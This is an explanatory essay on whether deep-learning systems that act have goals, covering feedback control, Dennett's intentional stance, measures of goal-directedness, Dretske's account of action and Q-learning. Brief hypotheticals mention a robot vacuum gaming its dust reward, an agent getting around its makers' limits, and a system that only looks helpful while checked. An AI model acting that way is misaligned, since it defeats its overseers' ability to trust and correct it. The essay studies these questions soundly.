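# Whether deep-learning systems that act have goals, and how intentional behaviour differs from instinctive behaviour

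## What is being asked when we ask whether a network has a goal

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a network of simple connected units learns a task from examples or trial and error, instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. Some of these networks act by steering robots, playing games or editing files on a computer, and people who watch them say that the network wants to win or is trying to fix a bug. The question of whether such remarks are ever literally true of a machine, and what would make them true, is older than deep learning. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) revisits the debate among biologists and philosophers in the mid-twentieth century, who used tadpoles and salmon as examples. He doubts that the processes they called goal-directed have much in common beyond the impression they make on human observers.

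In the minimal sense that everyone can accept, a goal is an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed. The dispute is about what else a system needs in order to have a goal.

### Four cases

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough. Saying that it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees adds almost nothing for someone who knows the wiring, since "on below 20, off above" already covers everything the device will do. It may even mislead, because a person trying to keep the room warm would do something about a broken boiler, which a thermostat can't do. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities (representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy). They put a motion-sensitive light switch at the bottom, as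 it has little more than a fixed response to a stimulus. The thermostat belongs close by, perhaps a little higher, because what it does changes what it senses next.

Suppose an insect flies towards a light, and its whole routine is to turn to the brighter side and fly on. Both this routine and the description "It is trying to reach the light" correctly predict that the insect will come back on course after a gust of wind. But the description also suggests that the insect has some use for the light and would give up if the light turned out to be worthless, and nothing in the routine supports that. Okasha points out that the mid-century theorists would have classed the flight as goal-directed, while students of animal minds use it as an example of behaviour that is not. In the broader usage, which is more convenient, behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to reach an outcome from different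 starting points and despite disturbances. The insect and the thermostat both meet that standard, which leaves open whether either of them wants anything.

A rat presses a lever and a food pellet drops. If the rat is trying to get food, and not just pressing the lever whenever there is one, it should press less once it stops wanting the food or the lever stops producing it. A habit would continue for a while after either change. Psychologists base their tests for telling an aim from a habit on this difference.

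The last case is a language-model agent, a language model run in a loop with tools so that its outputs change files, programs or websites. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A programmer asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent prints the file, works on it, and reports that it has added a diagram. The phrase "it is trying to add a diagram" is very useful here because it lets anyone guess that the agent will read the file before changing it. There is no practical alternative, since nobody could work this out from the billions of numbers inside the model.

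The phrase's usefulness may reflect how little we understand the mechanism as much as anything about the machine. It is least useful for the thermostat, which engineers understand completely, and most useful for the language model, which they understand poorly.

### How a network comes to act

A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. In a deep-learning system, the rule is a trained network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over a hundred experts, explains that data passes through layers of connected units, and that each connection has a strength, or weight. When the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The features that the layers respond to come from these adjustments, not from a programmer.

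For example, in a video game where a paddle moves up or down to return a ball, the policy takes in the screen, s, and gives a probability, π(a | s), to each move, a. The symbol θ stands for all the weights together.

In supervised learning, each training example is paired with its correct output. Someone records a good player, and the correct output for each screen is the move the player made. Training adjusts θ so that π gives that move a higher probability. Robot engineers do the same with recorded demonstrations and call it behavioural cloning. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes the hope that the policy will reproduce the demonstrated behaviour in new situations, and notes that engineers often follow cloning with reinforcement learning to improve the result.

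Reinforcement learning does without the correct answers. The network plays, choosing moves by its own probabilities, and at the end of the game the training program computes a number, the reward R: say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the simplest version, the program then makes this change for every move the network made:

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which to shift the weights to make move a more likely on screen s, and η is a small step size. After a win, every move in the game becomes slightly more likely, and after a loss every move becomes slightly less likely, even the good ones. A single game can't separate good moves from bad, but over many thousands of games the good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses, so the errors average out. If R = 1 throughout and the recorded player's moves replace the network's own, the formula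 is supervised learning again. In reinforcement learning, however, the network's moves determine which screens it gets next, so training can favour a move for what it leads to much later.

One feature of the formula matters a great deal for the question of goals. R appears in the update and nowhere else. In the ordinary set-up the policy receives the screen as its input and never receives the reward, which the training program uses to change the weights from outside. So it does not follow, from the fact that reward shaped a network, that the network is after reward. (The word causes trouble in its own right. The psychologist's reward is a pellet that the rat sees, smells and eats. The engineer's reward is a number in a program.)

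Language models go through a longer version of this. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then fine-tune it on chosen examples (supervised learning) and apply reinforcement learning. The reward comes either from human judgements of the model's answers or from an automatic check, such as whether its code works.

Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes this as the normal condition of working agents, whose makers rarely, if ever, update the weights. Developers don't have to do this. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning still happens mainly before deployment, but that some recent systems continue it afterwards. A model's behaviour can also change while its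 weights stay frozen. When the same researchers gave a model runs of related tasks, keeping its past attempts in its input raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%.

Once a network's weights are frozen, reward no longer shapes it. If the system is still directed at a goal, whatever directs it must lie in those weights, in the text it is working from, or in a combination of the two.

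A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program turns it into an agent, and Bolin describes how this works in Codex. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of which folder it is working in, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the command that prints the README. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool request and control goes back to the user.

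Codex makes each of these calls self-contained. The prompt carries the user's request, the commands so far, their results and the model's earlier reasoning from one call to the next. So if the agent has the goal of adding a diagram and keeps it for an hour, it does so largely through a growing document that the model rereads on every call and that has no close equivalent in a rat.

Engineers use the word "goal" for these systems, but in a sense too weak to settle whether a network has one. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) settles on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (LLM is short for large language model). He includes "to achieve a goal" because the loop has a stopping condition, and he denies that such agents can form goals and intentions of their own. Chai and Railton are less categorical. They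 say that, for now, people mostly set the end goals from outside, and the system's freedom lies in choosing sub-goals and carrying out plans.

### Function, reward and what the system aims at

People who say that a network "is trying to" do something may mean that its makers built it to do that, that training rewarded it for doing that, or that the network itself aims to do it, and one of these can be true without the others.

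A function is what selection, training or design shaped a thing to do, whether or not the thing has that as a goal. The standard biological example, which Okasha takes from the philosopher Larry Wright, is freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. Wright proposed using artificial lights to find out what the plankton steer by, and his answer was that they keep the light around them roughly constant. That is the goal of the behaviour. Its function is the benefit that made evolution favour it, which Wright took to be a steady supply of oxygen and Okasha thinks is more likely to be avoiding predators. The plankton need not detect predators at all. In a tank with a lamp and no fish, we would expect them to keep following the light even though it no longer benefited them.

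Okasha qualifies the distinction between a behaviour's goal and its function. If the behaviour brings about its goal, and the goal brings about some benefit, then reaching the goal was itself beneficial, and the goal can just as well be called the function. The two are clearly distinct only where the benefit tends to accompany the goal without being caused by it, as safety from fish tends to accompany dim water.

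Suppose a company trains a robot vacuum cleaner in simulated rooms, where dust always appears as dark patches, and rewards it for every gram of dust that enters the bin. The robot's function is to keep floors clean, but it could also earn a high reward by tipping out its bin and collecting the dust again. The trained robot might steer towards clean floors, dust in the bin or dark patches. It might also have nothing that deserves to be called a goal, only a large stock of responses that happened to work. These robots could all behave alike in the simulation, but in a real house with a spotless floor and a dark rug, one that steers towards dark patches would keep scrubbing the rug.

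Watching the robot more closely in the simulator would not show which goal it has. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* notes that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy, so even flawless performance does not show what was rewarded. Okasha similarly objects that an animal's actual behaviour fits too many candidate goals to pick one out. This ambiguity is the main reason for wanting to look inside the network.

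### What might be inside

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and is used when the system acts. For example, some robot vacuums learn a map of the room. If someone moves the sofa, the map is wrong, but the robot still uses it to plan its route. None of this requires consciousness, and Okasha stresses that cognitive scientists routinely speak of representations in parts of an organism that aren't aware of anything.

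Researchers often look for representations in a network by training a probe, a small classifier that reads some feature, such as the position of the sofa, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it, and information that the network does not use is not a representation in the sense just given.

A need is a condition that must be met for a system to survive or function, whether or not the system detects it. A drive is an internal state, such as thirst or the urge to breathe, that pushes behaviour towards meeting a need. A robot vacuum cleaner needs charge in its battery. If a low-battery signal sends it back to its dock, that signal functions as a drive. Without such a signal, the robot still needs charge, but it keeps running until the battery is empty.

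"Intentional" has two senses, and many arguments switch between them. In the everyday sense, it means "on purpose". A system's behaviour is intentional in this sense when the system produces it because it wants an outcome and expects the behaviour to lead to it. Philosophers also use the word for anything that is about something, as a belief or a map is. The robot vacuum's map is about the room, so the map is intentional in the philosophers' sense, but it does not follow that the robot does anything on purpose. Instinctive behaviour contrasts with intentional behaviour in the everyday sense, because it is a ready-made response to a cue and does not depend on the system's expecting or valuing the outcome.

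### Why it matters, and the kinds of answer on offer

Whether a network has a goal matters for prediction, safety and moral status. If we knew what a system aims at, we could predict what it will do in untested situations, which we cannot do from a list of its past responses. An agent is useful because it is free to find its own means, but if it used that freedom to pursue an aim its makers never intended, it might also find ways around the limits they set. Many people also think that a being with wants of its own has a claim on us not to frustrate them without reason, a claim that a thermostat presumably lacks.

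The answers fall into three groups. The first treats goals as patterns in behaviour, so a system has a goal when describing it as having one captures what it does. The second grounds goals in the system's history of selection or learning, or in how it keeps itself alive. The third treats goals as internal states that guide action.

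## The view that goals are patterns in behaviour

People mostly work out what others want by watching them. If a dog scratches at the front door, tries the back door when nobody comes, and settles down after its walk, its owner can tell, without knowing anything about its brain, that it wanted to go out. Some philosophers take this practice as a guide to what goals are, and hold that a system has a goal if assuming that goal is the best way to predict what the system does. On this view, the claim that the dog wanted to go out can be true without anyone finding anything further inside the dog.

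### Feedback and self-correction

The modern form of the view owes a lot to engineering. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) grew out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried unsuccessfully to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The essay classified behaviour by how an object's output relates to its input, and deliberately ignored the object's internal structure. It defined behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

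A clock fails this test because its hands aren't moving towards any final state, even though people build clocks for a purpose. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes because it works by negative feedback, using signals from the ship to reduce the error in its course. If the ship turns, the error grows and the torpedo turns too.

Feedback can also fail when a machine corrects too strongly. The machine overshoots, overcorrects in the other direction, and swings wider and wider until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The likeness encouraged them to describe machines and organisms in the same terms. They weren't strict behaviourists, though. They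 admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they held that the purpose of a voluntary human act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation.

Later philosophers, notably Ernest Nagel, named the two marks of goal-directed behaviour in the broad sense, plasticity and persistence. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) describes a system as plastic if it reaches an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it does so despite disturbances. A hunting falcon is both, since it heads for its prey from anywhere in the field and adjusts its flight when the prey runs. Neither definition refers to aims or wants, so together they may explain talk of goals without presupposing any.

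A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It rolls to the bottom from any side, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau goes through Nagel's attempts to exclude such cases and, for nearly every one, finds a new system that qualifies but doesn't seem to have a goal. If the system must depend on at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length changes with the temperature. If at least two independent forces must restore the system to its goal, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies.

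### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a different way to exclude the marble. He distinguished between strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the system's make-up. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it wants and what it ought to believe given its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and well.

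Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply the idea to a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. Similarly, saying that the marble "wants to be at the bottom" leaves out how fast it rolls and how far it overshoots, while the physics covers both and is no harder to use. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, is at the other extreme. Its policy network plays at a high level even without searching ahead, when it only reacts to the current board. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" is very short and predicts a good deal. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the stance, and Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline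 case because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

Dennett argued that the stance would be needed even by someone who could predict every physical event. He imagined Martians with this ability watching a stockbroker order shares in General Motors. They correctly predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have ordered by letter, or a different broker could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these possibilities have in common, they have missed something about the world. The same would be true of someone who knew a network's weights well enough to predict its behaviour without the stance.

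Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) argues that a pattern is present in some data if the data can be described more economically than by listing them item by item. The description can be useful even if it gets some items wrong. Such a description can exist whether or not anyone has noticed it, which is why Dennett regarded goals as real, even though we only pick them out by taking up the intentional stance.

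This seems to me the best version of the view, one might say, and it has several things going for it.

This view explains how an octopus and a person can both want the same crab despite their very different nervous systems, since they share the same pattern of behaviour. It also allows for attributions to be wrong, because an attributed goal may predict behaviour badly. And it can be applied to trained networks today, when nobody can identify a goal from their weights.

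### Turning the stance into a number

Orseau and colleagues made the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One hypothesis is that the triangle is a "device", which picks each move by looking up its last move and the contents of the cell ahead in a table. There are 24 such situations and about 10¹⁴ possible tables. The rival hypothesis is that it is an "agent", which heads for one of the balloons by a best route but makes mistakes at some rate. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

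P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

One of the probabilities on the right is an average over all the tables, and the other is an average over all the goals and error rates. A hypothesis does well if a large share of its versions would have produced the observed moves.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one. They strongly favoured the agent hypothesis even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and could have taken 36. This was because the balloon was hard to reach, and a triangle following a simple table of reactions would rarely have got there. The odds favoured the device hypothesis for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker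 might well have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. In words, their score is how much better we predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues the goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. For a single decision, measured in bits, this is

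G = max over β of the average of [log₂ p_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system takes in it, and n is the number of actions available. The probability that a pursuer of the goal would take that action is p_β(a | s), which is proportional to exp(β · U), where U is the value of the action's expected result according to the goal. The number β represents the pursuer's competence. At β = 0 the pursuer acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. Choosing the best-fitting β allows a clumsy system to count as having the goal. For a series of decisions, the terms are summed.

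In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Guessing at random gives each direction a probability of ½, and log₂ ½ is −1. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best-fitting pursuer predicts every move with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If the mouse goes towards the cheese nine times in ten, the best-fitting pursuer does so with probability 0.9. The average logarithm is then 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47, so the score is about 0.53 bits.

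| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.53 |
| Eight times in ten | 0.28 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 1 |

The last row is correct, though it looks like an error, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is just as predictable from the cheese's position as one that always seeks it, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, and they note that others could give avoidance a negative score. They also prove that doubling all the values in U leaves the score unchanged, and that a system scores zero for any goal its actions cannot affect. If the goal is unknown, a computer can search a class of candidates for the one with the highest score.

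The two methods use different baselines, so they can give different results for simple machines. A thermostat that always switches the heating correctly would get the maximum score from MacDermott and colleagues' formula, because the goal of staying near 20 degrees predicts its switching perfectly and random guessing does not. The comparison with a device is harder to pass, because the rule "on below 20, off above" predicts the switching just as well as the goal does. A high score in bits therefore shows that behaviour is goal-directed in the weak sense that covers thermostats and insects, but not that we need the intentional stance to predict it.

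Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute, and they changed the question from how well one goal fits to what sort of process is likely to have produced the policy. One process picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. Their score is the ratio

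G(π) = P(π | random reward, then a near-best policy) / P(π | random policy)

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a realistic system, so the method generates many policies by each process and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from the reward-based process, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A policy scores highly if it is close to the best for many possible rewards. Another version uses sparse rewards, where only a few states or moves earn anything. This favours policies that look many steps ahead.

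In small artificial environments, the classifier's most informative clue was whether a policy chose to stay where it was. Policies with high scores did this less and kept more future states within reach. Xu and Rivera also tried the method on a language model, where a classifier that read the model's internal activity could distinguish training with a sparse signal from training with a dense one. Their definition assumes that a sparse signal gives a model goals, and this result falls well short of showing that. The idea that a goal should be simple is probably the more lasting contribution, because it bears on the oldest complaint about the approach.

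### Whether some goal fits any behaviour

With enough freedom in choosing goals, an observer can find one that fits anything. The observer could say that a man who sleeps through his alarm wanted to sleep through it, or that a stone by the road wants to lie exactly there. MacDermott and colleagues make this problem precise. If the candidate goals may refer to the system's own actions, then any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation can get the maximum score for being directed towards doing just what it does. They conclude that there would be little point in measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it outputs.

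Their remedy is to consider only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. The alternative is to penalise complicated goals. In the most general version of their theory, Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a goal's starting weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. A goal that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight, and can overcome this only by predicting better. Xu and Rivera's sparse rewards serve the same purpose.

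The view has a reason for these restrictions beyond saving the theory, since it concerns prediction. "He wanted to do exactly what he did" fits a person's past behaviour perfectly but doesn't help predict what he will do next. Curve fitting has the same problem, because a sufficiently wiggly curve passes through every data point and is useless for predicting the next one.

This view still leaves some choices to the observer. How many bits a goal takes to describe depends on the language of the description. Orseau and colleagues also found that the balance between agents and devices depends on how heavily the observer penalises computing time. With no penalty, any agent can be described as a device by adding a fixed number of bits. With a heavy penalty, almost everything may look like an agent, and they suggest handicapping the agent hypothesis to compensate. These choices should not change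 how clear cases are classified, but they might change borderline ones.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows a subtler kind of misfit. They computed the best policy for a grid in which the agent had to reach a goal region near a cliff, and then made the region larger. The score for the real goal fell, because reaching the region became easier and so was weaker evidence that the policy aimed at it. When the computer searched for the goal itself, it kept finding a high-scoring one, which was to reach only the nearest squares of the region, where the policy always went. The policy's ordinary behaviour could not show whether it aimed at those squares or at the whole region. Someone would have to block the nearest squares and see what happened.

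### Seeking what is not there

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to accounts like that of Rosenblueth and colleagues, who had defined a goal as a relation to some other object. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole is surely waiting for a mouse, even though there is no mouse for it to be related to. People have likewise searched for the fountain of youth, which does not exist. Tugby treats the cat as part of a wider "problem of failure". If we identify a system's goal from the outcomes it reaches, we cannot identify the goal when it reaches none. The cat's crouching alone fits the goal of catching a bird as well as that of catching a mouse.

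Tugby shows how hard it is to define waiting for a mouse in terms of what the cat would do if one came out. Suppose we say that the cat is waiting for a mouse if it would chase one that appeared. If its owner would offer it salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat might lose interest in the mouse, yet it is still waiting for one now. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't waiting for cream. We could add that the cat would catch the mouse "if nothing interfered", but if interference just means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition is empty.

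The intentional stance works better here because it attributes beliefs as well as desires. If the cat wants a mouse and believes there is one in the hole, we can predict that it will stay by the hole, tense at a scratching sound and perhaps leave when someone blocks the entrance. The belief is false, but the predictions do not depend on its being true. A desire for cream would not explain why the cat is sitting there. But this account includes beliefs, so it does not give a philosopher who hoped to reduce goals to movements what they wanted. And if all the cat's behaviour fits "mouse" and "small furry animal" equally well, a defender of the view has to accept, as Dennett did, that there may be no fact about which of them the cat wants.

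The measures are stricter than the stance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the mouse from the cheese example searching a grid that contains no cheese. The paper objects that the definition is too permissive, because every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese. But it acknowledges that the score in this case is zero, so the definition seems too strict instead, since a mouse that searches every corner gets no credit for it. Testing the same mouse in many grids, some of them with cheese, would largely solve this, and an animal psychologist would do that anyway.

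### The blue-minimising robot

The writer Scott Alexander described this robot in a 2011 essay. It moves about with a camera and a laser, and fires at any spot where the camera picks up enough blue. Anyone watching it destroy one blue object after another would say that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram, which is unharmed, and ignores the projector. If a stuck filter in its own vision made everything look blue, the robot would fire at everything and do nothing about the filter.

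The objection is that the robot fitted the pattern but never had the goal. A defender of the view can answer that the robot fitted the pattern only in ordinary rooms. If its goal were to reduce blue, it would fire at the projector, and it doesn't. The very short rule "fire where the camera shows blue" predicts its behaviour in every room. So once the evidence includes unusual rooms, the view correctly implies that the robot is better described as a device.

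Only some odd cases are evidence that a system lacks goals. A person who didn't know she was wearing tinted glasses would also misjudge colours and do nothing about the glasses, but we would conclude that she had a false belief, not that she had no goals. The robot's behaviour counts against its having a goal because evidence doesn't change it. Someone who wanted less blue would try something else after fifty shots had passed through the hologram.

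The reply is sound, but it leaves a practical difficulty. Until someone thinks to test the robot with the hologram, it gets an excellent score for reducing blue. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which the system is tested, and that a spurious goal may predict behaviour well there because it is correlated with the true one. They suggest changing the system's circumstances to separate the two. Someone who had read the robot's program would have known how it would respond to the hologram without any test, but a trained network has no such program to read.

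### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more generally from such difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the formal model the researchers chose, not a property the system has by itself.

Their central argument concerns how finely we specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it still go if it couldn't eat the cheese until tomorrow? We can add a condition to any goal described by a list of conditions to get a slightly different goal, and in general we have no method for deciding between the two. A researcher must choose the conditions before measuring anything, and the result depends on that choice.

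They also argue that the models fail when agents respond to each other. If two mice in the grid are competing for the same cheese and one sees the other walk away from it, its best move depends on whether the other has lost the scent or is bluffing. Each mouse's best behaviour depends on the other's, and the amount of computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Another worry is that the measures don't distinguish between not wanting something and being unable to get it. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that a method published by Everitt and colleagues in 2025 may help here. It estimates what a language model is capable of, then compares the model's performance with what it could achieve by using those capabilities fully.

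The argument about competing mice shows that some goals are hard to measure, but there could still be a fact about what those goals are. The argument about fineness is a more serious objection to the intentional stance, but Dennett had already accepted most of its conclusion. He never claimed that we could detect a goal without choosing a way to describe the system. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves acknowledge that, on his account, several interpretations may be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

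A result can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. The speed of a train depends on what we measure it against, but everyone who measures it against the platform should get the same figure. Similarly, once researchers fix the candidate goal, the variables and the baseline, the mouse that goes towards the cheese nine times in ten scores 0.53 bits, whoever does the calculation. Bedau made an older argument against the suggestion that a system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in its supposed goal. He objected that undiscovered animals have goals that interest nobody, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. Both points are right, but neither affects Dennett's view, because a description can predict an animal's behaviour well even if nobody has ever seen the animal.

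So the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's 2025 paper overstates the case against the stance, though it is a fair warning against reporting a single score as the amount of goal-directedness in a system. Rajcic and Søgaard would keep such measures, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions and recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. For some purposes, a measure with stated assumptions may be enough. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems on five observable dimensions of intentional-like behaviour, so that the degree of human oversight can match the result. A regulator could use such a scale without deciding what goals are.

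The defender has more reason to worry about goals that fit all the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour later. It may be harmless to say that there is no fact about whether the cat wants a mouse or any small furry animal. But for a capable AI system, the candidate goals might be "help the user" and "look helpful while people are checking". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable, because a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well. A defender can reply that the two goals would produce different behaviour in some possible situation, and that the pattern includes what the system would do there. That may be true, but the pattern then extends well beyond the observed behaviour, which is the only part available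 to people deciding whether to trust the system.

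## The view that goals come from a history of learning or from staying alive

If a bird pecks at a red bead while looking for food, it has failed at something, whereas a glacier that melts before it reaches the sea has not. Two kinds of account try to explain why the bird fails by its own standard, and not just by one that an observer applies to it. One appeals to how the bird came to peck at red things, the other to what it must do to stay alive. On both accounts, a goal is more than a pattern in behaviour, so two systems could behave alike even though only one has a goal.

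Having a standard of success isn't enough to have a goal. A heart also fails when it stops pumping, but few people would say that a heart has a goal. The bird's goal must therefore come from something its heart lacks.

### Learning to eat red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and he tried to explain what this involves without assuming thoughts from the start. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions for a piece of behaviour, B, to be an action:

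- The system has internal states of some type, R, that correlate with a feature of its environment, E.
- The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
- It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at all sorts of things, and the red pellets turn out to be good to eat. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. As the bird eats, a connection forms between that state and pecking, because the state occurs when there are red pellets to eat. If the state had occurred in response to dead leaves instead, pecking would have brought no food and the connection would not have formed.

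For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and he was willing to call it a belief that a red pellet is there. The state causes the pecking because of what it represents. This also explains how the bird can be wrong when a red bead puts it into the same state. The bird is mistaken because its own earlier meals made that state represent pellets.

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, asked why the connection between an internal state and behaviour has to come from learning. Evolution could have produced a chick that pecks at red things from the day it hatches, and an engineer could wire a robot to do the same. A quick answer is that too much would count as acting without this requirement. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold, and its designer connected that state to the heating because of this correlation. The scarlet gilia, a wild flower that Dretske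 discussed, changes the colour of its flowers in midsummer, so something inside it must track the season.

Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying because it shows only that we wouldn't like the result. He adds that agents should have some independence from the information that went into making them. The chick's pecking reflects what happened to its ancestors, while the other bird's reflects its own experience. That difference is real, but it hardly shows that goals begin with learning. Natural selection also preserves behaviour because of its effects, and it would be strange if a newborn foal's first search for milk had no aim and its second did. Butlin grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument, because he thinks the theory has a different fault.

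### Why an image classifier is a problem

AlexNet, a network from 2012 that did much to make deep learning popular, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning, with a correct label for every picture. It satisfies all of Dretske's conditions. After some training, a certain pattern of activity inside the network goes with pictures of pandas. The network has learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. It learned to do so because the pattern went with pandas, since the training program kept the weights that connected the two. By Dretske's theory, AlexNet acts. (Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, on the grounds that intelligence has to be learned and artificial things are not products of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had already written about learning in artificial networks.)

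Butlin thinks it is wrong to call AlexNet an agent. It performs a function, as a heart does, but it isn't pursuing anything. Someone could insist that it is trying to label pictures correctly, so this intuition needs an argument. Butlin argues that AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Even if it did, say because a camera turned to the left each time the network answered "panda", this effect would play no part in training, because the training program corrects each answer using only that picture's label.

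### How a later reward changes an earlier choice

Reinforcement learning does take account of what follows an output. Butlin's main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. It learned by a method called Q-learning. The value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the training program updates the estimate:

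Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves at each update. The part in square brackets is the value suggested by the reward and the new state, minus the previous estimate.

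Suppose a robot in a game has to pick up a key and then open a door. Picking up the key earns nothing, and opening the door earns 10 and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let both values start at 0.

On the first pass, the robot picks up the key. The reward is 0 and the door's value is still 0, so the key's value stays at 0. The robot then opens the door and receives 10. The difference in brackets is 10 − 0, and half of that is 5, so opening the door is now worth 5.

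On the second pass, picking up the key again brings no reward, but it leads to a state in which the best action is worth 5. The difference is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and half of that is 2.25, which becomes the value of picking up the key even though that action has never directly brought a reward.

| Passes completed | Value of picking up the key | Value of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
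| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Very many | 9 | 10 |

Suppose the robot could instead pick up a coin at the start, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. The coin's value can never rise above 1, so after two passes the key has the higher value. A robot that chooses the action with the highest value will then take the key, although the coin gives a larger immediate reward. It does so because having the key has led to a larger reward in the past.

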